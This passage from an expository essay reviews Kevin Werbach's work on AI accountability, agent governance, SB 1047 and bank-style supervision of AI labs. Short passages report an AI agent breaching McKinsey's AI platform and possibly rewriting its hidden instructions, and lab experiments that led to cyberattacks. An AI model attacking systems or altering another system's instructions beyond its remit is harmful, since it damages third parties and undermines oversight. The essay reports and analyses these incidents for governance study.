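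To map the risks, the chain would ask which stores will have the cameras, who decides whose picture goes on the list, how long it stays there and what a guard does after an alert. Wharton Executive Education's *Operationalize AI Accountability*, practical guidance that Werbach contributed to in September 2025, tells companies to write down what a system should and should not do. Its example of a red line is using facial recognition in sensitive contexts. Because people collect prescriptions at drugstores, the chain might reasonably decide that its stores are a sensitive context and not go ahead.

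If the chain goes ahead, it has to measure how often the system is wrong. According to the interview *Tabassi transcript*, the qualities to look for include reliability, security, privacy and fairness, and people must agree on what each one means before they can measure it. A seller's accuracy figure can mislead. Suppose 10,000 people pass the cameras in a day and ten of them are on the list. The system catches nine of them and wrongly flags one in every thousand of the others. That makes about ten false alerts, so more than half of its alerts are wrong. If it wrongly flags members of one ethnic group five times as often, a store where most customers belong to that group could have close to fifty false alerts a day. An average across all stores would hide this, so the chain needs results for each store and each group.

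Managing the risk means acting on those results. The chain could require a closer match before the system sends an alert, which would spare more innocent people but miss more thieves. It could have an employee compare the two pictures before anyone approaches a customer, or remove the cameras where they work badly. The 2025 guidance recommends a governance board with people from legal, risk, ethics and operations, and a named person or team with authority to deal with problems. The company should also keep records of how it tested and changed the system, and continue testing after launch.

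The chain would have to answer for how it used the system, as Rite Aid did, and blaming the algorithm probably wouldn't help. The seller may face consequences too. According to the Cybersecurity Law Report's *FTC's Rite Aid Order*, the case was the first to extend "algorithm disgorgement," an order to delete models or algorithms built from improperly obtained data, to third parties. Both sides therefore have reason to specify in the contract who does the testing and who deletes what.

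The guidance says companies should use models they can explain to non-experts, and that "if a decision can't be explained, it can't be trusted." This rule is hard to follow. A facial recognition system, for example, scores how alike two pictures are but gives a guard little explanation for the score. Werbach himself told The Inquirer that explaining AI involves a big set of technical challenges. Taken literally, the rule would exclude many of the systems companies are now buying, including chatbots. A more sensible rule would require companies to explain why they relied on a system and what their tests found.

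Werbach advises companies to show "reasonable care" rather than perfection. They should understand the risks, follow known good practice and take account of the setting. But good practice is still mostly unknown. In a 2025 interview with Knowledge at Wharton, he said most companies were struggling and didn't know what others were doing, and that even the most advanced had questions about which methods worked. He declined to promise a list of best practices, since a company that builds models has different problems from one that buys them. The lab would first find out what companies do.

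### Trust in the system or in the company

Werbach's blockchain book was about trust, and he returned to the subject in "Trust in AI," an article published in October 2025 in the Oxford collection *AI in Society*. Trust is also a recurring theme in his case to companies, in which he often cites an Edelman survey. The 2024 Wharton article reports that the American public's trust in AI fell from 50% to 35%. The 2025 version describes the same figures as measuring trust in AI companies.

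In *The Legal Life of Trust*, Angel (2026) objects to treating trustworthiness as a property of an AI system instead of the corporation behind it. Engineers can standardize and audit a system's technical qualities, but focusing on them plays down the imbalance of power between the parties and the vulnerability of the person who has to trust. In the drugstore, better cameras would mean fewer false alerts, but a customer stopped by the guard would still have little power against the chain.

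Werbach's approach mostly avoids this problem because he assigns accountability to people and organizations. The problem can still arise with the checklists, where a company may pass every technical test and give customers no way to complain. His definition of accountability includes redress for harm, but none of the six steps in the 2025 guidance is specifically about giving outsiders a way to challenge a decision.

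### AI agents and business risk

The lab held its first research conference on 6 February 2026, with 24 researchers chosen from more than 160 submissions. Much of the worry there was about agents, AI systems that take actions on a user's behalf. Sarah Bird, who heads responsible AI products at Microsoft, said that anyone in a company can now make an agent in minutes, and that her own business program manager was doing so. The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative reported her remarks in *The Wharton Accountable AI Research Conference Asks Who Should Govern AI*. On Werbach's podcast, *The Road to Accountable AI*, Oliver Patel, who runs AI governance at the drug company AstraZeneca, similarly said he thought the biggest hurdle was governing AI when everyone in the workforce can build it. A company that updates its AI inventory only once a year will miss most of the agents its employees make.

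In the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *Governing AI Agents* (2026), Jon Iwry, a fellow at the lab, describes a week in March 2026 when Amazon's retail site had several serious outages, one lasting six hours. Internal documents mentioned a "trend of incidents" involving AI-assisted changes. Amazon said that only one incident involved AI tools directly, and that an engineer had followed bad advice that an agent had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon then required more reviews by senior engineers.

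Iwry blames the limits of language models, which he says predict text without understanding the world. But an outdated wiki can mislead a capable engineer too, so those limits aren't needed to explain the incident. Models have also improved quickly since he wrote, so an argument for oversight that depends on their weakness will not last. His recommendations are sounder. He wants senior staff to review changes that affect revenue or customers, and agents to cite current sources. He also wants companies to be able to undo a change and to know in advance how far a failure could spread.

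His other piece, the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *Two Early 2026 AI Exposures* (2026), describes data exposures at two companies. A security researcher found that Sears Home Services had left 3.7 million chatbot transcripts and 1.4 million audio recordings in databases without passwords. Some recordings had continued after the call ended, picking up household noise. At the consulting firm McKinsey, a security company's AI agent got into the internal AI platform, which held 46.5 million chat messages, in less than two hours. McKinsey reported no evidence that anyone other than the researcher had reached client data.

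As Iwry says, both companies had made familiar security mistakes that ordinary precautions would have prevented. The McKinsey case also involved a new risk, because the agent could have rewritten the hidden instructions that shape the platform's answers. An attacker could have changed the advice consultants received without touching the software's code. Iwry therefore wants companies to track changes to these instructions and, after a breach, to check both what data the attacker took and whether anyone altered the system's behavior.

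### Paperwork and commercial pressure

Critics doubt that programs like these change much. *Against AI Half Measures* argues that people discussing AI law often equate accountability with audits, assessments and certifications, but that protecting people requires substantive rules. In 2023, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which Werbach had advised on broadband, asked whether accountability practices could have a meaningful impact without legal standards and enforceable limits on risk.

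Werbach's own examples describe companies' staff and committees, but they don't show whether customers suffered less harm as a result. The 2025 guidance praises JP Morgan for having more than 20 people working on responsible AI governance, Salesforce for its Office of Ethical and Humane Use, and Mastercard for its AI Governance Council.

He replies that accountability, unlike a statement of values, forces a company to face constraints and trade-offs and to assess its own work. He also thinks that AI needs legislation, but only as part of the answer, and that companies can act well without a legal threat. He told The Philadelphia Citizen that no company wants to admit after a disaster that it never tried to prevent one. That is true, but a manager with a deadline may still take the risk.

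Commercial pressure is the harder problem because Werbach promotes accountability partly as a way to move faster. The Wharton School's webinar description, *Accountable AI*, presents it as a way to accelerate effective AI use, not to slow or stop development. Accountability and speed are often compatible, as when early testing prevents an expensive recall. When they conflict, as they might over a profitable system that treats some customers unfairly, the business case favors going ahead, and the only reason left for accountability is Werbach's first, that it is the right thing to do.

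In 2024 Werbach said a "tidal wave" of AI regulation was coming, and the threat of it was expected to help make companies accountable. But by 2026, according to the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, European lawmakers had provisionally agreed to delay several major deadlines in their AI law, and the US Justice Department had joined a legal challenge to Colorado's. Customers may put steadier pressure on companies. At the February conference, Bird said that corporate boards had begun asking Microsoft for two-hour briefings on responsible AI before starting any project. Heather Domin of the technology services company HCLTech said her clients' requirements had stayed strong whatever happened in Washington. Both work for companies that sell AI services, so they should know what buyers ask for. But the shoppers in front of a drugstore's cameras don't buy the system, so they have no contract through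 which to make demands.

Werbach is writing *Accountable AI: A Practitioners Guide* with Radha Iyengar Plumb, an AI leader at IBM and a senior fellow at the lab. His 2026 CV also lists *Agents, Inc.* and *Supervising Risk: A New Deal for Artificial Intelligence* as works in progress. He is writing the second with Peter Conti-Brown, a Wharton scholar of financial regulation.

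## How governments should regulate AI (2022–2026)

Werbach was studying how governments should oversee algorithms before ChatGPT made AI a political subject. His current position on AI builds on two earlier articles, one on China's social credit system and one on American financial regulation.

### A second look at social credit

China's government published its plan for a national social credit system in 2014. The system is a collection of databases and lists, and it does not give every citizen a single score. On its best-known list, the Supreme People's Court names people who have failed to obey court judgments, many of them debtors. People on the list cannot buy plane tickets or seats on high-speed trains. Companies have records too, and regulators watch companies with bad records more closely.

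In *Orwell that Ends Well?*, Werbach (2022) saw China's social credit system as the world's most advanced prototype of algorithmic regulation, in which a government uses data and software to get people and companies to follow its rules. Western commentators usually describe the system as Orwellian, a picture he called "decidedly incomplete."

Werbach divided the system into three components. The first is infrastructure, meaning that the government treats data as a shared resource, like a road network. The second is feedback, in which the government uses the data to influence behavior, for example by barring debtors from flying to give them a reason to pay. The third is oversight, the principles and legal limits on how officials may use these powers. Western accounts tend to leave out oversight, but Werbach's revisionist view depends on it. In the abstract of a draft he first posted in 2020,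 he described China's effort as one "not only to expand algorithmic control, but also to restrain it."

He did not recommend copying the system, which he thought could turn out to be the West's future or a warning to it. The part about restraint is the hardest to accept, because Chinese courts answer to the Communist Party and citizens cannot count on them to enforce limits the party finds inconvenient. But American lenders, insurers and courts also use algorithms to score people, and they need rules about who may see the data and how someone can correct a mistake.

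### Companies too important to fail

Werbach wrote the other article, *Systemically Important Technology* (2023), with David Zaring, a Wharton colleague who studies financial regulation. They observed that arguments about big technology companies were mostly about speech, monopoly and privacy, areas where powerful companies may do harm while they prosper. They asked what would happen if one of these companies failed.

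Financial regulators call this systemic risk, the chance that one failure will set off others. In June 2021 an outage at Fastly, which speeds up the delivery of web pages, took down every site on the British government's domain, and people could not book Covid-19 tests. Researchers at RAND, a policy research organization, had modeled what would happen if a company's revenue fell by 1% and the damage spread to its suppliers and customers. In their model, Amazon caused the largest loss, $77 billion, ahead of every bank. GoDaddy, which registers domain names, caused the largest loss relative to revenue.

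After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress created the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a committee of regulators that can designate a company as systemically important, which brings stricter oversight. To judge how much damage a company's failure would do, the council looks at its size, its connections to others and how easily customers could replace it. The council also looks at debt, cash on hand and whether the company pays for long-term investments with short-term borrowing, to judge how likely it is to fail.

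Werbach and Zaring proposed that Congress create a similar category for technology, judging companies by their size, connections and replaceability. Even a huge company might not qualify if its services were easy to replace. If Google Maps went down, people could open another map, but a business whose cloud provider collapsed might be unable to move its systems in time, and the remaining providers might not have room for everyone. The provisional list of candidates included cloud companies, Zoom, GoDaddy and Workday, which makes human resources software, but not Facebook or Twitter.

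A council drawn from the FCC, the FTC, the Federal Reserve and other agencies would choose the companies. It would also make the agencies share what they know, since each has only part of the relevant information, according to *Systemically Important Technology* (Oxford Law Blogs, 2022). Designated companies would have to run stress tests, or drills for unlikely disasters, and write "living wills," or plans for an orderly collapse. They might also have to keep a fund for emergency repairs.

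Werbach and Zaring cited how well banks came through the pandemic as evidence that designation works. But the Federal Reserve and Congress were supporting the whole economy at the time, so the pandemic was a fairly weak test. Designation has worked less well for companies that aren't banks. The insurer MetLife submitted more than 21,000 pages to the council and still lost the vote 9–1. A federal judge then threw out the designation in 2016, and by the end of 2018 none of the four nonbank companies the council had designated remained designated. Large technology companies could also afford to contest a designation before the council and in court.

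### AI safety and AI governance

In August 2024, Werbach wrote two newsletter posts about a California bill. They dealt with the companies that build advanced AI, which had not been the main subject of either article. In the first post, *SB 1047* (Werbach, 2024), he divided AI regulation into AI safety and AI governance. AI safety means preventing the catastrophes that the most capable systems might cause. AI governance is the everyday management of risk that he expects from any organization that builds or uses AI.

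He thought both were necessary because they address different risks. A drugstore using facial recognition doesn't need to worry that its system will help someone build a bioweapon, but it should take reasonable steps against bias. Those steps would not stop a frontier model, one of the most capable available, from contributing to a mass attack.

Werbach wrote that industry and research centers had talked a lot about safety, while lawmakers had mostly worked on governance. The European Union's AI Act and President Biden's executive order on AI included limited disclosure requirements for the largest models, but most of their text was about more ordinary risks.

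The distinction helps a government decide whom to regulate. Only a few rich companies build frontier models, and they can bear duties that would be unreasonable for a drugstore. The distinction fits AI agents less well, because an ordinary business can now give a frontier model access to its own systems. Preventing a serious accident then depends on both the business and the developer.

### The argument over SB 1047

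State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more computing power than any model then in service. It addressed what the bill called "critical harms," which Carnegie Endowment (2024) listed as mass-casualty events, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and the spread of chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Werbach put the damage threshold at $500 million.

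Developers would have had to follow recognized safety practices, write a safety and security protocol, undergo audits and be able to shut down every copy of the model under their control. The state attorney general could have acted against any that did not comply.

Werbach had at first agreed with critics that the bill was unnecessary, vague and a threat to American AI. He changed his mind after reading the text and following the amendments. He still suspected that fears of catastrophe would prove overblown. But nobody knew where AI was heading and the possible harms were very large, so he thought reasonable precautions made sense.

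Werbach based much of his case on the words "reasonable care." Critics said that no developer could be certain its model would never enable a disaster. Werbach answered that the amended bill did not require certainty. Reasonable care is the ordinary standard in negligence law, and it requires the precautions expected of a normal company in the same position. He conceded that the bill left some uncertainty about what counted as compliance, and that a court or a malicious attorney general might read it too broadly, but he thought this was true of virtually any regulation.

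He dismissed the worry that the bill would stifle innovation at the big labs. They were spending tens of billions of dollars a year on what they saw as a race for survival, and he argued that regulation would not deter them, just as European fines had not made social media companies give up their business models. He also rejected the claim that the bill would kill startups, because the $100 million threshold excluded them.

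Opponents also warned that China would pull ahead. Werbach replied that China already had three AI laws and made developers of large language models pass extensive tests before release. The tests show that Chinese companies were regulated too, but not that they were paying for the precautions California wanted, since Chinese regulators care a great deal about political content.

In the second post, Werbach took more seriously the worry that the bill would discourage open models, whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download and run. He agreed with Meta that open models spread power beyond a few labs and let more people work on safety. The original bill required developers to be able to shut down their models, which they can't do for copies running on other people's computers. The amended version limited this requirement to copies the developer controlled. People who modified an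 open model took on duties of their own only if they spent $10 million doing it. Werbach found these terms reasonable.

Dean Ball, then a research fellow at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research group at George Mason University, argued against the bill in his newsletter, *Hyperdimensional*. He wrote that the law should govern what people do with AI rather than the models themselves, because a model is a general-purpose tool and its developer cannot foresee everything that others will do with it. He thought that holding developers responsible for misuse would lead them to restrict access and would hurt open models most.

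The Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor had raised a related objection, that safety is a property of a deployed system and its surroundings. Werbach called this one of the most compelling arguments against the bill. He agreed that it limits what developers can achieve, but he did not think it excuses them from trying. It is also easier to oversee a few developers than countless users.

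Ball's approach works well when the person who misuses a model is within reach of the law and can pay for the damage. It is weaker for the disasters SB 1047 was meant to prevent. Making a bioweapon is already a crime, and someone willing to kill thousands of people is unlikely to be deterred by another penalty. For such harms, Werbach had the better argument, as long as the developer's precautions make the attack harder.

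Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones could be just as dangerous, and ignored where a model was used. Werbach had feared that if the bill failed, no other serious safety measure would win enough support. He was too pessimistic, because in 2025 Newsom signed SB 53, which requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. *Scaling Laws* (Frazier, Rozenshtein and Wiener, 2025) discusses that law.

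### What bank supervision could add

Some of the amendments Werbach welcomed also made SB 1047 weaker at preventing harm. Legislators dropped a proposed state office for frontier models, which critics feared would try to expand its power. They also removed penalties for inadequate safety plans when no harm had occurred. The bill would then have relied largely on courts to decide, after a disaster, whether the developer had been careful enough.

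Bank supervisors try to step in earlier. In March 2025, Werbach and Conti-Brown, his co-author on *Supervising Risk*, began publishing a newsletter series on what its listing calls "lessons (and anti-lessons)" from bank supervision for people managing the risks of AI.

Fixed rules, liability and supervision deal with the same danger, such as a bank failure, in different ways. A rule might require a bank's owners to put up at least three cents of every dollar it invests, so that the bank can survive a 3% fall in the value of its assets. Anyone with the accounts can check whether the bank complies. But a bank can obey the rule and still be in trouble, for example if it has funded thirty-year loans with deposits that customers can withdraw tomorrow. Liability lets people sue after the bank fails, when there may be little left to collect. A supervisor sends examiners into the bank while it is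 still healthy. They read its internal records and can press managers to fix a weakness even when nobody has broken a rule.

Conti-Brown had developed this view of supervision with the historian Sean Vanatta. Their article *Risk, Discretion, and Bank Supervision* describes supervision as the joint management of financial risk by government and banks, and contrasts supervisors' discretion with bright-line rules. The article is about banks, and Werbach does not necessarily share its arguments.

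For an AI developer, the equivalent of a fixed rule might be a required test before release. Examiners could look at models the company was still developing. According to MacCarthy and Beier's *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* (2026), badly designed experiments at AI companies in the summer of 2026 led to cyberattacks on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and on government websites in Australia and the United States. The companies had not released the models involved, so a test before release would have come too late.

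Stress tests should be fairly easy to adapt. A supervisor could ask a lab to show what it would do if someone stole a model, or if an agent began attacking outside computers during an experiment, and then check whether the staff noticed in time. Conti-Brown separately made the case for AI companies in August 2026, when he explained how "bank-style supervision and stress testing" could help manage their risks, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Should AI Companies Be Supervised Like Banks?* (2026).

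Other parts of banking regulation don't carry over to AI. A bank's capital protects depositors because the bank's losses are in money. Werbach and Zaring found no clear equivalent in technology, where no single number measures how much risk a company is taking. A lab with billions in reserve is no better able to get back a stolen model. They also thought that financial panics, in which trouble at a bad bank drags down good ones, were peculiar to finance. And banks accept examiners in return for benefits such as deposit insurance and emergency loans, while the government offers AI developers nothing comparable.

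Examiners also have to understand what they are inspecting. Juneja and Sane (2026), in *Supervising what you cannot inspect*, point out that a supervisor could follow the reasoning of a bank's traditional scorecard for borrowers because it was a short list of factors that stayed the same for some time. AI models are harder to follow because they change continually and behave probabilistically. Juneja and Sane were writing about finance, but the difficulty is at least as great inside the companies that build the models. A supervisor could still examine how a lab tests its models, who can stop an experiment and what happened after the last accident.

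Even in banking, supervisors often fail to act on what they find. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved supervisory findings. The Federal Reserve concluded in its own review that its staff had seen serious weaknesses but had not made the bank fix them quickly enough. A supervisor of AI companies would probably struggle more, because those companies move faster and pay far better than the government.

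Discretion also creates a political danger. An essay in American Affairs about Conti-Brown and Vanatta's work warns that governments have used bank supervision for purposes other than sound banking, and that an administration might be tempted to use it to serve itself. The temptation would be greater with AI, because a supervisor with informal power over a lab could pressure it over what its chatbot tells voters.

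Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, raised a more basic difficulty in *Strategies for Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a guest contribution to Conti-Brown and Werbach's series. He wrote that the fundamental challenge is the "extreme heterogeneity" of AI tools, their uses and the harms that result. A hiring program, a medical scanner and a chatbot can fail in ways that have little in common, whereas bank examiners worry mainly about whether a bank will stay solvent.

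This is a good reason not to put every company that uses AI under one supervisor, and Werbach's distinction between safety and governance already suggests as much. It is less of a problem for a plan limited to a handful of frontier developers. A supervisor would still need different tests and experts to assess whether a model can help with a bioweapon and whether it can attack a website. But these companies have similar models and research methods, and regulators are unlikely to find a much more uniform group.

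### Self-regulation in 2026

In an August 2026 interview, a week before Conti-Brown's, Werbach explained "why companies can't be left to regulate themselves" and how governments should respond to AI's growing power, according to the summary of Knowledge at Wharton's *Can AI Companies Regulate Themselves?* (2026). In another interview, published on 7 October, he discussed AI's growing risks and why government regulation "may be necessary to keep frontier AI in check," according to Knowledge at Wharton's *AI Safety Has Reached a Critical Point* (2026).

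President Trump had met the heads of AI companies at the White House eight days earlier, after the summer's accidents. By 13 October the White House and leading developers had issued a voluntary "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities." In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) called it a positive step in many ways but said it left questions unanswered.

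Werbach's view of self-regulation had changed mainly in emphasis. In 2024 he had written that most of the big labs were seriously committed to safety but that voluntary efforts are sometimes insufficient. He had also supported a bill that would have bound the labs by law. "May be necessary" is, if anything, more cautious, although the phrase is Knowledge at Wharton's and not a quotation from him. He may have become more worried about the danger, which in 2024 he had suspected was overblown.
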